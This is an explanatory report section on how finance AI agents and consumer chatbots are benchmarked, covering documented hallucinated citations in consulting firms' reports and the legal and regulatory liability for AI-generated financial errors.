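Shah and colleagues also gave a customised version of ChatGPT the 238 classified papers as reference files, without training it. It scored 58.0% on the same question, well below the fine-tuned model. On this narrow task, with fixed categories and a few hundred good examples, fine-tuning worked better than supplying the examples as documents. The fine-tuned model still got almost a quarter of the papers wrong, and NYU Stern concludes that base models aren't reliable enough to replace human reviewers.

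## Tests of complete systems, agents and consumer chatbots

Fine-tuning suited Shah and colleagues' sorting task, but answering most questions about companies requires current documents. Products such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's therefore use an *agent*, a program in which a general-purpose model repeatedly chooses a step, calls a tool such as a filings search and reads the result until it is ready to answer. Developers call the software around the model (the instructions, the tools and the loop that runs them) a *harness*. As with other specialised systems, a test measures the model and the harness together.

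### The steps of a finance agent

A sample question in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), a test from a company that evaluates AI models, is to compare how efficiently Home Depot and Lowe's managed their stock in fiscal 2024. The agent has to calculate each retailer's *days inventory outstanding*, which is roughly how long goods sit in stock before a customer buys them:

days inventory outstanding = inventory ÷ cost of sales × 365

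Answering takes about five steps, and an error can enter at each of them.

1. The agent plans. It has to work out which reports cover fiscal 2024, which for both retailers ended around the start of February 2025, and which inventory figure to use. Some analysts take inventory at the end of the year and others the average of the opening and closing figures. For an invented company whose inventory grew from $20 billion to $24 billion, with a cost of sales of $100 billion, the first choice gives 88 days and the second 80.
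2. It searches for the filings. It may open the wrong year's report, or one that the company has since corrected.
3. It extracts the figures, and may take a number from the wrong column, miss the words "in millions" or use one division's figure for the whole company.
4. It calculates, usually with a calculator tool. Arithmetic is now less of a problem than what goes into it. Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFinance*, found that leading models often calculate correctly from the wrong inputs.
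5. It writes the answer and cites its sources. It may leave out a required figure or cite a page that doesn't contain the number. Hahn and colleagues also found that models come across evidence that should change a decision and then don't act on it.

If an agent gets each of five steps right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. A good agent can do better by going back to check a figure that looks odd.

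A false premise in the question can mislead the planning step. In *FinTradeBench*, Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models whether Nvidia's "pullback" in July 2025 was a buying opportunity. Nvidia's shares had not pulled back that month, but three of the four accepted the premise and recommended buying.

Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, recorded what agents did while researching companies. In the first tenth of a run, at least 80% of the tool calls were searches. The agents then mostly read pages, and finished with calculations. But some models skipped the search and went straight to a web address they remembered. Of the pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to open, 26.7% were on sites that hadn't come up in its searches. Remembered addresses failed much more often than those found by searching, either because the model had invented them or the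 site blocked the software.

### Samaya's FrontierFinance

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Samaya AI, which makes a research agent for finance, published a test on which their own product came first. The test has 220 requests of the kind an investment analyst gets. An easy one is to find the number of employees at US Steel. One of the hardest is to find large biotechnology companies with trial results due in 2025, rank them by how much analysts disagree about their value, and then examine the top company's share-price swings and its investors. Each request has a date, and the agent has to answer as if it were that date.

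Former analysts and bankers wrote 11,543 yes-or-no criteria for judging the answers, or about 52 per request. About three-quarters of the criteria check facts, such as whether the answer gives a particular revenue figure. Three general-purpose models (GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) judge every criterion separately, and the majority decides. The score is the average, over all N requests, of the share of criteria that the answer meets:

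score = (1/N) × Σ (criteria met ÷ criteria set)

Suppose a system's answers meet 30 of 50 criteria on one request and 9 of 10 on another. The score is the average of 60% and 90%, which is 75%. Pooling the criteria would give 65%, because the request with more criteria would count for more.

The experts also marked some criteria as essential, meaning an answer would be seriously incomplete without them. The table gives both scores and the cost of running the model.

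| System | Harness | All criteria (%) | Essential criteria (%) | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samaya, high effort | Samaya's own | 56.0 | 61.7 | $1.81 |
| Samaya, standard | Samaya's own | 52.9 | 58.5 | $0.93 |
| Claude Fable 5 | open-source | 49.2 | 57.6 | $4.06 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | open-source | 46.8 | 57.2 | $3.03 |
| Kimi K3 | open-source | 46.4 | 56.4 | $0.90 |

The test measures how complete and correct an answer is on the points the experts chose, which is useful to a buyer but is not a hallucination rate. An answer usually misses a criterion by leaving something out, so a score of 56% doesn't mean that the other 44% was hallucinated. The formula also doesn't deduct marks for a false statement that no criterion covers, so an agent could add invented details to a good answer without lowering its score.

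Samaya's lead warrants caution. Its experts wrote over 4,500 requests, published 220 and kept the rest for internal development and later releases. If Samaya tuned its system on the unpublished requests, the system would have learned what these experts expect in an answer, even without having seen the public ones. Samaya's standard version also beats Claude Fable 5 by 3.7 points on all criteria but by only 0.9 on the essential ones. The costs in the table leave out Samaya's data index and any outside data services, so they understate what its system costs to run.

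The time limit may also have affected the ranking. Zhang and colleagues told every agent to finish within 300 seconds or 200 tool calls, whichever came first. Kimi K3 averaged 336 seconds, so it must have hit the limit on some requests, probably many. Vals AI, which created the open-source harness, allows two hours.

In the company's favour, Samaya has published the 220 requests and the marking software, so outsiders can repeat the test. It also reports where its system does badly. The system scored 80% on essential criteria for the easiest third of the requests and 37% for the hardest third. No system met more than 33% of the criteria when it had to search the market for companies that fit a description. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two analysts could reasonably pick different companies, so some of the lost marks may be unfair.

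### The same models with different tools

The comparison without Samaya's product is more useful for judging specialisation. Zhang and colleagues gave three general-purpose models the same requests twice, first with only their makers' web search and then with the open-source finance harness, without changing the models' weights.

| Model | Web search only (%) | Finance harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
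| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT 5.5 | 20.7 | 43.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7 | 30.5 |

GPT 5.5 more than doubled its score, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 12 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve, although it made as many tool calls as Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini's answers were much shorter than the other models', at about 860 tokens on average, which may have lowered its score on a test with 50 criteria per request.

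In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the finance harness raised scores by an average of 11.5 points, while the nine models they ran in it scored from 30.5% to 49.2%. They conclude in one place that the harness affects performance more than the model does, and in another that it affects performance as much. The second conclusion is closer to their results.

It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the finance-specific tools. The harness has six tools, which are American company filings search, share price lookup, web search, a page reader, a search within long pages and a calculator. Only the first two are specific to finance, and the agents rarely looked up share prices. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the harness with each tool removed in turn, so the page reader or the calculator may have mattered more than the filings search. The agents also worked for longer with the finance harness.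 Claude Opus 4.8 spent 156 seconds on a request, compared with 54 seconds when it had only web search.

### Vals AI's Finance Agent

Vals AI runs the best-known public ranking of finance agents and tests every model in the same harness. Its *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on 19 November 2026 with 69.5%, ahead of Gemini 4 Neon (68.6%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (67.9%). Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, came sixth with 67.5% and cost 18 cents a question, compared with $4.83 for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra came 27th with 60.8%.

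The 38 highest-ranked models are all general-purpose, so the ranking shows how well general models perform with finance tools but does not compare them with finance-trained models.

Scores from different versions of the test are not comparable. OpenAI's o3 had the best score on the first version, 48.3%, according to The Decoder. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 64.4% in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026). Vals AI then made the questions harder and the marking stricter, and the best score in June was Gemini 3.5 Flash's 57.9%. The current version, 2.1, seems to differ from version 2 as well. Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.4% on version 2 in October, according to LLM Reference's *Finance Agent v2*, and has 67.7% on version 2.1.

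Vals AI had experts review the 927 questions in version 2. It ranks models only on 450 questions that it keeps private so developers can't train on them. Each model answers every question three times. The same three models that judge Samaya's test mark the answers against a list of weighted checks, some of which are "dealbreakers". An answer that fails a dealbreaker scores zero, however good the rest is. This suits finance because one wrong number can make an otherwise sound analysis useless.

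The main score gives partial credit to answers that pass the dealbreakers. Vals AI also reports the share of answers that pass every check, which in June was 11 to 13 points lower than the main score. The best models passed every check on only about 46% of the questions.

Scores varied widely between kinds of work. In June, the best scores were above 70% for analysing earnings and for general questions about filings, but only between 45% and 50% when the agent had to adjust companies' figures to make them comparable. No model scored above 23% for building financial models or for analysing past takeovers.

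One of Vals AI's examples shows how hard it is to mark such answers. The question was whether the health insurer Centene had to pay its customers a rebate for 2020 or 2025. American insurers owe rebates if they spend too small a share of premiums on medical care. The agent correctly reported that Centene spent 86.2% in 2020 and 91.9% in 2025, both above the highest threshold of 85%. It was also correct that Centene had come closer to owing a rebate in 2020. But it wrote that the rule applies to each state and plan separately, and that Centene had paid rebates in both years. It scored 60 out of 100 because, according to the answer key, Centene owed nothing in either year.

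The agent cited a news report that a Centene subsidiary had to pay $87.5 million in rebates to customers in Missouri in September 2025. If the report is correct, the agent was more accurate than the answer key. Vals AI aims for questions with one unambiguous answer, but this one appears to have two, depending on whether it refers to the company as a whole or to its local plans.

### Jobs that take an expert days

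A second test, also called *FrontierFinance*, is unrelated to Samaya's. Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, most of whom work for the data company S&P Global or for Kensho Technologies, published it in April 2026. In each of its 25 tasks, an agent has to find the data itself and build a complete financial model, meaning a spreadsheet that projects a company's accounts or calculates what it is worth in a takeover. An error of one percentage point in the assumed discount rate can change a valuation by hundreds of millions of dollars.

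For ten of the tasks, finance experts built the same spreadsheets, and other experts marked all the results.

| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (%) | 77.2 | 70.9 | 61.8 |
| Spreadsheets not worth repairing, out of 10 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Average time (hours) | 18.3 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

The experts did only slightly better overall, and GPT-5.4 outscored them on three of the ten tasks. The second row may matter more to a bank, because six of Claude Opus 4.6's ten spreadsheets had faults so serious that starting again would have been quicker than fixing them. Its average of 62% barely reflects this. The gap may have closed since, because both models now have successors and the harness was deliberately basic, with a computer screen and a command line but no finance tools.

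Krumdick and colleagues also tested a model as a judge, and it consistently gave the agents' spreadsheets higher marks than the human experts did. Its marks correlated with the experts' at only 0.20, rising to 0.62 when it had the detailed marking guide. This gives some reason to doubt Samaya's and Vals AI's scores, which also come from model judges, although checking whether an answer contains a certain figure is easier than judging a spreadsheet. Zhang and colleagues chose their three judges because they closely matched a panel of nine in early experiments, but the larger panel, also made up of models, could be lenient in the same way.

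Newer models still do poorly on work of this length. DeepFinance, which Hahn and colleagues published in November 2026, has 21 tasks from private equity and investment banking that take a professional 27 hours on average. The agent gets about 19 files, some of which conflict. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 57.6% of the criteria, though the top four set-ups were too close to tell apart.

### Saturn's test of consumer chatbots

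Ordinary savers type their questions into ChatGPT or Gemini rather than using any of these harnesses. In September 2026 the British company Saturn published *Artificial Authority*, a test of 18 popular models on 121 questions about money in Britain, including pensions, tax and debt. Its headline result was that the models got 57% of answers wrong.

The fullest public account of Saturn's test is Randall (2026), *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. Saturn asked each model every question five times, marked more than 10,000 answers, and left one retired model out of the averages.

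| Group | Wrong or incomplete answers (%) |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 57 |
| Easiest questions | 46 |
| Hardest questions | 88 |
| Paid-for models | 49 |
| Free models | 63 |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning (best) | 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (worst free model) | 82 |

Saturn passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. This is a harsh standard for a long answer. If an answer needs six points and a model gets each of them right 90% of the time, it will get all six right only 53% of the time, but it would score 90% under Samaya's marking.

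Most of the failures Randall lists were omissions. Of these failures, 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% were incomplete in other ways. Together, these amount to about 32% of all answers. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers, and outdated rules about 1.3%. Most of the 57% failure rate therefore comes from incomplete answers rather than hallucinations. GPT-4o's answers about sustainability reports had a similar pattern, with far more incomplete answers than invented ones. An omission can still be costly if the missing item is a tax deadline.

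The invented and mistaken rules could seriously harm users. Claude Haiku 4.5 got a pension rule wrong in a way that could have cost the user £17,500 in tax, according to 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. Another model made up a rule that people who move abroad can stop repaying their student loans. Chen (2026), in *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time*, reports that a Gemini model told a borrower that a break from mortgage payments would not affect their credit score.

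Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers. Randall says it has more than 750 firms as customers, and those firms have an obvious interest in the finding that free chatbots are unreliable. The errors are still real, but Saturn chose the questions and decided what a complete answer had to include. It also has not published a score for its own software on the same questions, so the test can't show whether a specialised system would do better.

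Saturn also has not stated in its public summary whether the chatbots could search the web, which makes the result harder to interpret. Some of the models missed tax changes that were about to take effect. A model without search would often make this mistake, and one with search should make it less often.

### Independent tests

The British consumer organisation Which? has less of a stake in the outcome, although it sells its own money guidance to members. In September 2025 it asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. One question included a deliberate mistake, asking how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance when the limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed it and gave advice that could have led the user to break the tax rules.

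In 2026 Which? tested the free versions of five tools on 15 common questions about money. Its researchers marked each answer out of 20 for accuracy, so partly correct answers earned some credit, unlike in Saturn's test. Gemini was the most accurate, at 67%, followed by Copilot (66%), Google's AI Overviews (61%), and ChatGPT and Perplexity (both 58%).

These tools had clearly been searching the web, because several cited Reddit threads and YouTube videos, but they still made errors. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that doesn't exist and sent users who had lost track of a pension to a service that has closed. Copilot and Google quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. When the question didn't mention Britain, some tools gave American insurance rules.

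OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave different answers when OpenAI tested it with search switched on, which suggests that ChatGPT may not have searched for every question in this test. Google objected that 15 questions are too few. This is a fair objection to the ranking, since Perplexity came first in Which?'s broader test in 2025 and joint last in this one, but it doesn't apply to the individual errors.

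Other consumer tests add little. Encore, whose software helps advisers with estate planning, found that four free chatbots gave misleading answers on that subject (PLANADVISER, *Popular AI Chatbots Struggle With Estate Planning, but Pass CFA Exams*). Like Saturn, Encore was testing a free alternative to what its customers sell. *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did* (Taylor, 2026) compared chatbots with certified planners for the magazine Kiplinger and found that the chatbots' guidance was often sound but took too little account of people's circumstances.

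All of these tests used general-purpose chatbots, so they provide a baseline but no comparison with specialised products. Tax rates vary by year and country, so a specialised system that searched only current official British guidance could have avoided many of the errors. Training a model on last year's guidance would have fixed the answers that used American rules, but could have made outdated answers more likely.

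### Separating the software from the weights

A test of whether finance tools help more than finance training would need to run a general model and its finance-trained version, each with ordinary search and with finance tools. None of the tests above ran all four combinations.

Two of Zhang and colleagues' three models gained 12 and 23 points from a better software harness, and GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on FinanceBench rose from 19% to 85% when it received the right pages. The matched comparisons of model weights found smaller and less reliable effects: a gain of about 9 points in Tong and colleagues' test, a gain of fewer than 4 on the ESGenius questions, and a loss for Fin-R1 on BizFinBench.v2. These experiments used different questions and marking rules, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared exactly, but the software gains are large enough that software probably does affect accuracy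 more than specialised weights do.

Better data doesn't improve every kind of answer, however. Agrawal and colleagues tested six general-purpose models on 400 expert-checked questions about large American companies, with and without the relevant filings and share prices. They gave the judge the same evidence for both sets of answers, since it might otherwise have favoured those written with documents it could also see. All six models did better on questions about share-price movements when they had this material, but four did slightly worse on questions about companies' accounts when they had the filings.

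Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in picking out the relevant figures. FinanceBench and FinTradeBench measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The answer to a FinanceBench question is often a single figure, which the model can't give without the page. FinTradeBench's questions call for an overall judgement, and a model can write a reasonable one from general knowledge.

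The same researchers came closest to directly comparing a specialised model with a general-purpose model given specialised data. On 257 questions that involved share prices over time, they tested ChatTS-8B, a small model built to read such series directly, and GPT-5.4-mini, a general-purpose model that wrote its answers using results from a forecasting program. They conclude that summarising the data for a general model works better than relying on a small fine-tuned one. This favours the specialised system built around a general model, but ChatTS was trained on time series, not finance, and the two models differ in more than their training.

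Samaya's winning system combines custom models with its own data, tools and search. Zhang and colleagues report no results for a version with a general-purpose model in place of the custom ones, so the win doesn't show whether the custom models made the system better. Such a comparison wouldn't be hard to run, because Vals AI has published its harness and Samaya its 220 requests. Anyone with a finance model and the general-purpose model it was built on could test both, with and without the finance tools.

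## Recorded errors and the rules on who answers for them

Companies have published or sold documents containing false claims that probably came from AI, and some have had to withdraw the documents or refund part of a fee. Most of the best-documented cases since 2025 involve the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit many of the world's largest companies.

### Errors in consulting firms' reports

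KPMG published a report on customer service and AI agents in October 2025. In June 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. According to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the Financial Times that KPMG had wrongly described their use of AI. KPMG withdrew the report more than seven months after publishing it and began an investigation.

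GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, labelled 16 of the other 40 citations hallucinations, mostly because the title or author was wrong, but it listed a likely real source for each. It was unsure about 12 more and couldn't trace the remaining 12. For the 33 citations with a likely source, it also checked whether the source supported KPMG's claim.

| GPTZero's verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
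|---|---|---|---|
| Real source, cited accurately enough | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination | 6 | 4 | 6 |

An accurate citation was no sign of an accurate claim, since only one of the five accurately cited sources fully supported what KPMG wrote. Six of the 16 "hallucinated" citations led to a source that fully supported the claim. All four organisations that complained are among the 14 cases in the last column. These organisations know their own systems, so their complaints are good evidence that GPTZero judged their cases correctly.

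In one of the unsupported claims, KPMG wrote that the Austrian electricity company Verbund used AI agents in its energy services. The press release that best matches the citation is about a Swedish start-up that Verbund's investment arm had funded, and it doesn't mention AI agents. For another claim about AI agents, KPMG cited a Japanese railway's 2019 press release, which doesn't mention AI. GPTZero suspects that KPMG's staff used an AI referencing tool, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of its use as unconfirmed.

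The next part of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* series, in July 2026, covered four reports by PwC Middle East. In one of them, PwC wrote that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using "Citizen Pulse", its AI system for analysing feedback from the public. None of the pages PwC cited mentions Citizen Pulse. GPTZero found signs of earlier PwC surveys in Australia under that name, but not of the AI system.

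Only four citations in the four reports met GPTZero's definition of a fake. More often, the reports cited a real source that didn't support the claim. In a report on electric vehicles, PwC said China had 13 million public charging points and cited the International Energy Agency, whose figure for 2024 was 3.58 million. GPTZero thinks the 13 million was the agency's count of electric cars sold. If so, PwC mislabelled a real number, an error that a check for invented sources would miss.

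According to The Decoder, PwC told the Financial Times that it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations" but didn't explain how the errors had occurred. One link in its reports carried a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT. This suggests that someone used ChatGPT for research, but not that ChatGPT wrote the claims.

False claims in such reports can spread to other AI systems. GPTZero published screenshots of Perplexity, ChatGPT and Gemini repeating claims from one of the PwC reports. It also found that newspapers, blogs and AI search results contained false claims from an EY report on loyalty-scheme fraud. According to AB magazine, which the accountancy body ACCA publishes, EY Canada recalled a 2025 report, apparently the same one, in May 2026 because up to 60% of its references were hallucinated. A finance system that searches the web and treats Big Four reports as reliable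 could therefore give a false answer even when it reproduces its source accurately.

GPTZero's November 2026 allegations about Accenture are more disputed. It flagged 31 of 245 citations in three papers. Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) explains that only one of the papers was an official Accenture publication, a paper on agricultural policy written with IE University in Spain. Accenture researchers had posted the other two. The agriculture paper credited AI with 99.1% accuracy in detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador, but GPTZero says the cited study was about cocoa in Africa.

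Accenture promised to correct the agriculture paper. It said its review had found human error and no evidence of AI hallucinations, but declined to say how it had reached that conclusion. GPTZero's count is also questionable evidence of AI use, because its definition includes real publications cited with the wrong title, date or author, which are mistakes that people and ordinary reference software also make.

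Deloitte's Australian firm acknowledged using AI in a 237-page report on the welfare system, for which it had charged the government $290,000. The employment department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a nonexistent book on a subject outside the colleague's field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). In *Deloitte's Citation Situation & GPTZero's Citation Solution*, Shmatko, Esau and Cui counted 19 hallucinations among the report's 141 citations.

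Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't affect the findings. Fortune's *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research* (November 2025) raised similar concerns about a million-dollar report for a Canadian government. AB magazine says Deloitte acknowledged the errors in both cases.

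None of these documents was an audit, but Paoli also notes that in June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, warned that the Big Four were failing to monitor how AI affected audit quality.

### Bloomberg's news summaries

Bloomberg's AI summaries are the closest of these cases to an error by a specialised financial system. In January 2025 Bloomberg began putting three AI-written bullet points at the top of its news articles. *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025) quotes a New York Times report that Bloomberg had corrected at least 36 of these summaries by late March. In one case, a journalist correctly reported that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but the summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs.

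The model was working from the correct article, so a failed search can't explain the error. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Bloomberg as saying that its subject experts evaluated the summaries to refine the model. The product was specialised to some degree, then, but it isn't clear whether the model itself had any financial training.

Bloomberg said that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards, according to Best of AI's *Bloomberg's AI-Generated News Summaries Had At Least 36 Errors Since January* (2025), a digest of other outlets' stories. If the 36 corrected summaries were all of the other 1%, Bloomberg would have published only about 3,600 in three months, or roughly 40 a day. If it published many more, either fewer than 1% were faulty or some faulty summaries went uncorrected.

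### Why these cases give no error rate

Calculating an error rate requires a count of all the documents the same tool helped to write, including the accurate ones, and nobody has published that count for the consulting firms. The errors found so far aren't a representative sample. GPTZero's software looks for faulty citations, so it will miss a wrong revenue figure in a report whose citations are all correct.

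None of the cases is known to involve a specialised finance or ESG model. Deloitte disclosed using a service for general-purpose models, PwC's link came from ChatGPT, and the tools behind the KPMG and Accenture papers, if any, are unknown. This doesn't show that specialised models are safer, because far more people use general-purpose ones.

Banks, advisers and fund managers appear in these cases mainly as the subjects of errors, as UBS did in KPMG's report, probably because their own errors are harder to see. A consulting report stays online, where anyone can check it, while a bank's answer may go to a single customer or into a credit file. Cho and colleagues' estimate for a working Korean financial service relied on the service's own records, which no outsider could have inspected. The errors about Verbund and Chinese charging points also come from consultants' reports, not from companies'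 own sustainability disclosures, where correcting a wrong figure a year later may look like a routine revision.

### A recommendation to a client

Who has to answer for a wrong figure depends largely on where it ends up. In an invented example, an AI assistant tells its user that a packaging company emitted 5,200 tonnes of greenhouse gases last year, but the correct figure is 52,000.

An investment adviser might rely on the answer to recommend the company's shares to a customer who wants low-carbon investments. In the United States, Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to use reasonable diligence, care and skill when they recommend an investment to a retail customer. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, also prohibits false or misleading communications by brokers.

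British firms must make sure that what they tell customers is fair, clear and not misleading. Since 2023 the Consumer Duty has also required them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. In the EU, advisers have had to ask clients about their sustainability preferences since August 2022, so a tenfold error in a company's emissions figure could make a recommendation unsuitable even if the shares were a sound investment.

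Giving a customer one wrong number doesn't automatically breach a duty of care. A broker who had checked the figure against the company's report would have a reasonable defence if the report itself was wrong. A broker who had copied the figure from a chatbot without checking it would have a much weaker one. Having checked is less of a defence under rules against misleading communications, because those rules concern what the customer was told.

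Firms remain responsible when they use AI. In December 2025, FINRA added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report, warning firms about hallucinations and reminding them that its rules apply whatever technology they use. It suggested measures including keeping logs of prompts and answers, recording which version of a model produced an answer, and having people check the output. In a 2024 statement, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, likewise said that investment firms' management is responsible for decisions made with AI. The statement also covers staff who use a public chatbot without their managers' knowledge.

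### A figure in a company's report

The packaging company might instead use the assistant to draft its own annual report and print the 5,200 tonnes. American investors who sue over a false statement under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, have to show that it was material (important to a reasonable investor) and that the company made it knowingly or recklessly, so an honest mistake isn't enough. It is unsettled when publishing an unchecked AI figure becomes reckless, but a company that knew its tool often made such errors would be in a weaker position.

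The standard is stricter when a company registers new shares for sale. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, the company is liable for a material misstatement in the registration document even if it made the mistake in good faith. The company could therefore be liable for a tool's wrong figure in that document but not for the same figure in another.

Materiality also varies between companies. A tenfold error in an emissions figure may hardly matter to investors in a small software firm, but it could matter a lot to investors in a company that has to pay for each tonne it emits.

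American federal law does little to require companies to publish emissions figures. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, suspended it within weeks when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in court a year later. A company that chooses to publish an emissions figure can still be sued if the figure is misleading.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires companies to publish sustainability reports, but changes that negotiators agreed in December 2025 narrow it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and annual turnover above €450 million. Smaller companies may still report voluntarily or because a bank or customer asks them to.

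Where the directive applies, board members are collectively responsible for the report, and national law determines who can sue them. An outside reviewer must also provide limited assurance, a statement that nothing came to their attention to suggest the report is materially wrong. This is weaker than an auditor's opinion on financial accounts, and the reviewer doesn't check every number, so a wrong figure with the right unit and a plausible size could go unnoticed.

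### A bank's own decision

A bank might use the 5,200 tonnes to set the interest rate on a loan that is cheaper for low-emission companies. The bank would then charge too little and be the main loser, since it would have misled no customer and published nothing. Bank supervisors treat this as *model risk*, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or that staff use for the wrong purpose.

American supervisors set out the usual approach to model risk in 2011 guidance called SR 11-7. Developers test a model and document its limits, people independent of them check it, and the bank keeps monitoring it in use. Supervisors expected banks to do this for models they bought as well as those they built.

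The 2011 guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which describes a credit-scoring formula better than an assistant that answers questions in prose. The Bank of England's rules also count methods with qualitative output as models, so a language model fits their definition more easily. Those rules have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

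Independent checks of a question-answering system would have to cover the search software and the data as well as the model. If a wrong emissions figure came from a badly converted table, a bank that had tested only the model could miss the fault. The bank would also need to repeat the tests when the supplier changed the model.

### Who answers for a chatbot's statements

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot said that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, but the airline didn't allow this and refused to pay.

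Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a "remarkable submission", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, according to Business Law Today.

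Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the website, but the tribunal didn't expect customers to check one part of a site against another. This reasoning could matter for financial products that attach a source to each figure. If a bank's chatbot told a customer the wrong interest rate and linked to a page with the right one, the link might not protect the bank. A tribunal would probably be less sympathetic to a professional analyst who didn't open the link.

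The decision has limited force as a precedent because it came from a small-claims tribunal, not a court, and applies only to that dispute. Moffatt used the chatbot in the month that OpenAI first released ChatGPT, so it was probably an older and simpler program, although PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents the case as one of AI hallucination. Lawyers still cite the decision for newer chatbots because the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked.

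Courts have been less consistent about the companies that make general-purpose chatbots. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia in 2025, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT warned users that it could make mistakes and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. A few months later, a court in Hamburg issued an interim order that barred xAI from spreading a false claim its chatbot Grok had made about the campaign group Campact. In both cases, the subject of the false statement brought the case, not a user who had lost money by relying on it.

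A saver who asks a general chatbot directly has much less protection than a client of a regulated firm. The chatbot's maker normally has no duty to assess whether an investment suits them, and its terms of use warn against relying on the answers. In Britain, a customer can complain about a regulated firm to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and can order compensation. The ombudsman normally can't hear a complaint about ChatGPT, even over a mistake as costly as the pension error in Saturn's test.

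If a bank's chatbot and ChatGPT run on the same model and make the same mistake, the bank's customer will usually have a way to recover the loss, but the ChatGPT user may not. New EU rules on defective products, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, won't close this gap because they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses.

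### Rules for specialised models

The conduct and disclosure rules apply to firms and their actions, so they don't set a lower standard for a firm that uses a model with financial training. A bank could cite such training as evidence that it chose its tool carefully. That argument would be stronger if the bank had tested the model against its base model on the relevant task, because financial training made the model worse in several of the matched comparisons.

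The EU's AI Act treats broad and narrow models differently. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. A model that can do only a narrow set of financial tasks may fall outside these duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model usually takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training, which is far more than fine-tuning on a few thousand financial examples requires.

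Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are also high-risk under the Act, whether they use a specialised or a general-purpose model. Neither part of the Act treats specialised models as less prone to hallucination.

### What human review catches

Firms often promise that a person will check the AI's answers. How much this helps depends on how many errors the reviewers catch:

wrong answers delivered = answers × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

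Suppose a bank's system produces 10,000 answers and 5% of them, or 500, are wrong. If reviewers catch and correct 80% of the errors, 100 wrong answers still get through. These figures are invented, and the table shows how the result changes when they vary.

| Error rate | Answers reviewed | Catch rate | Wrong answers delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | all | 80% | 100 |
| 5% | one in ten, at random | 80% | 460 |
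| 2.5% | all | 80% | 50 |
| 2.5% | all | 60% | 100 |

In the last row, the bank has bought a model that makes half as many errors, but its reviewers have become less careful because they rarely find any. As a result, customers receive as many wrong answers as before.

A second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because the errors that get past one careful reader are often the hardest to see. If the first reviewer missed 100 wrong answers, a second who caught 80% of them would leave 20, but one who caught only 30% would leave 70.

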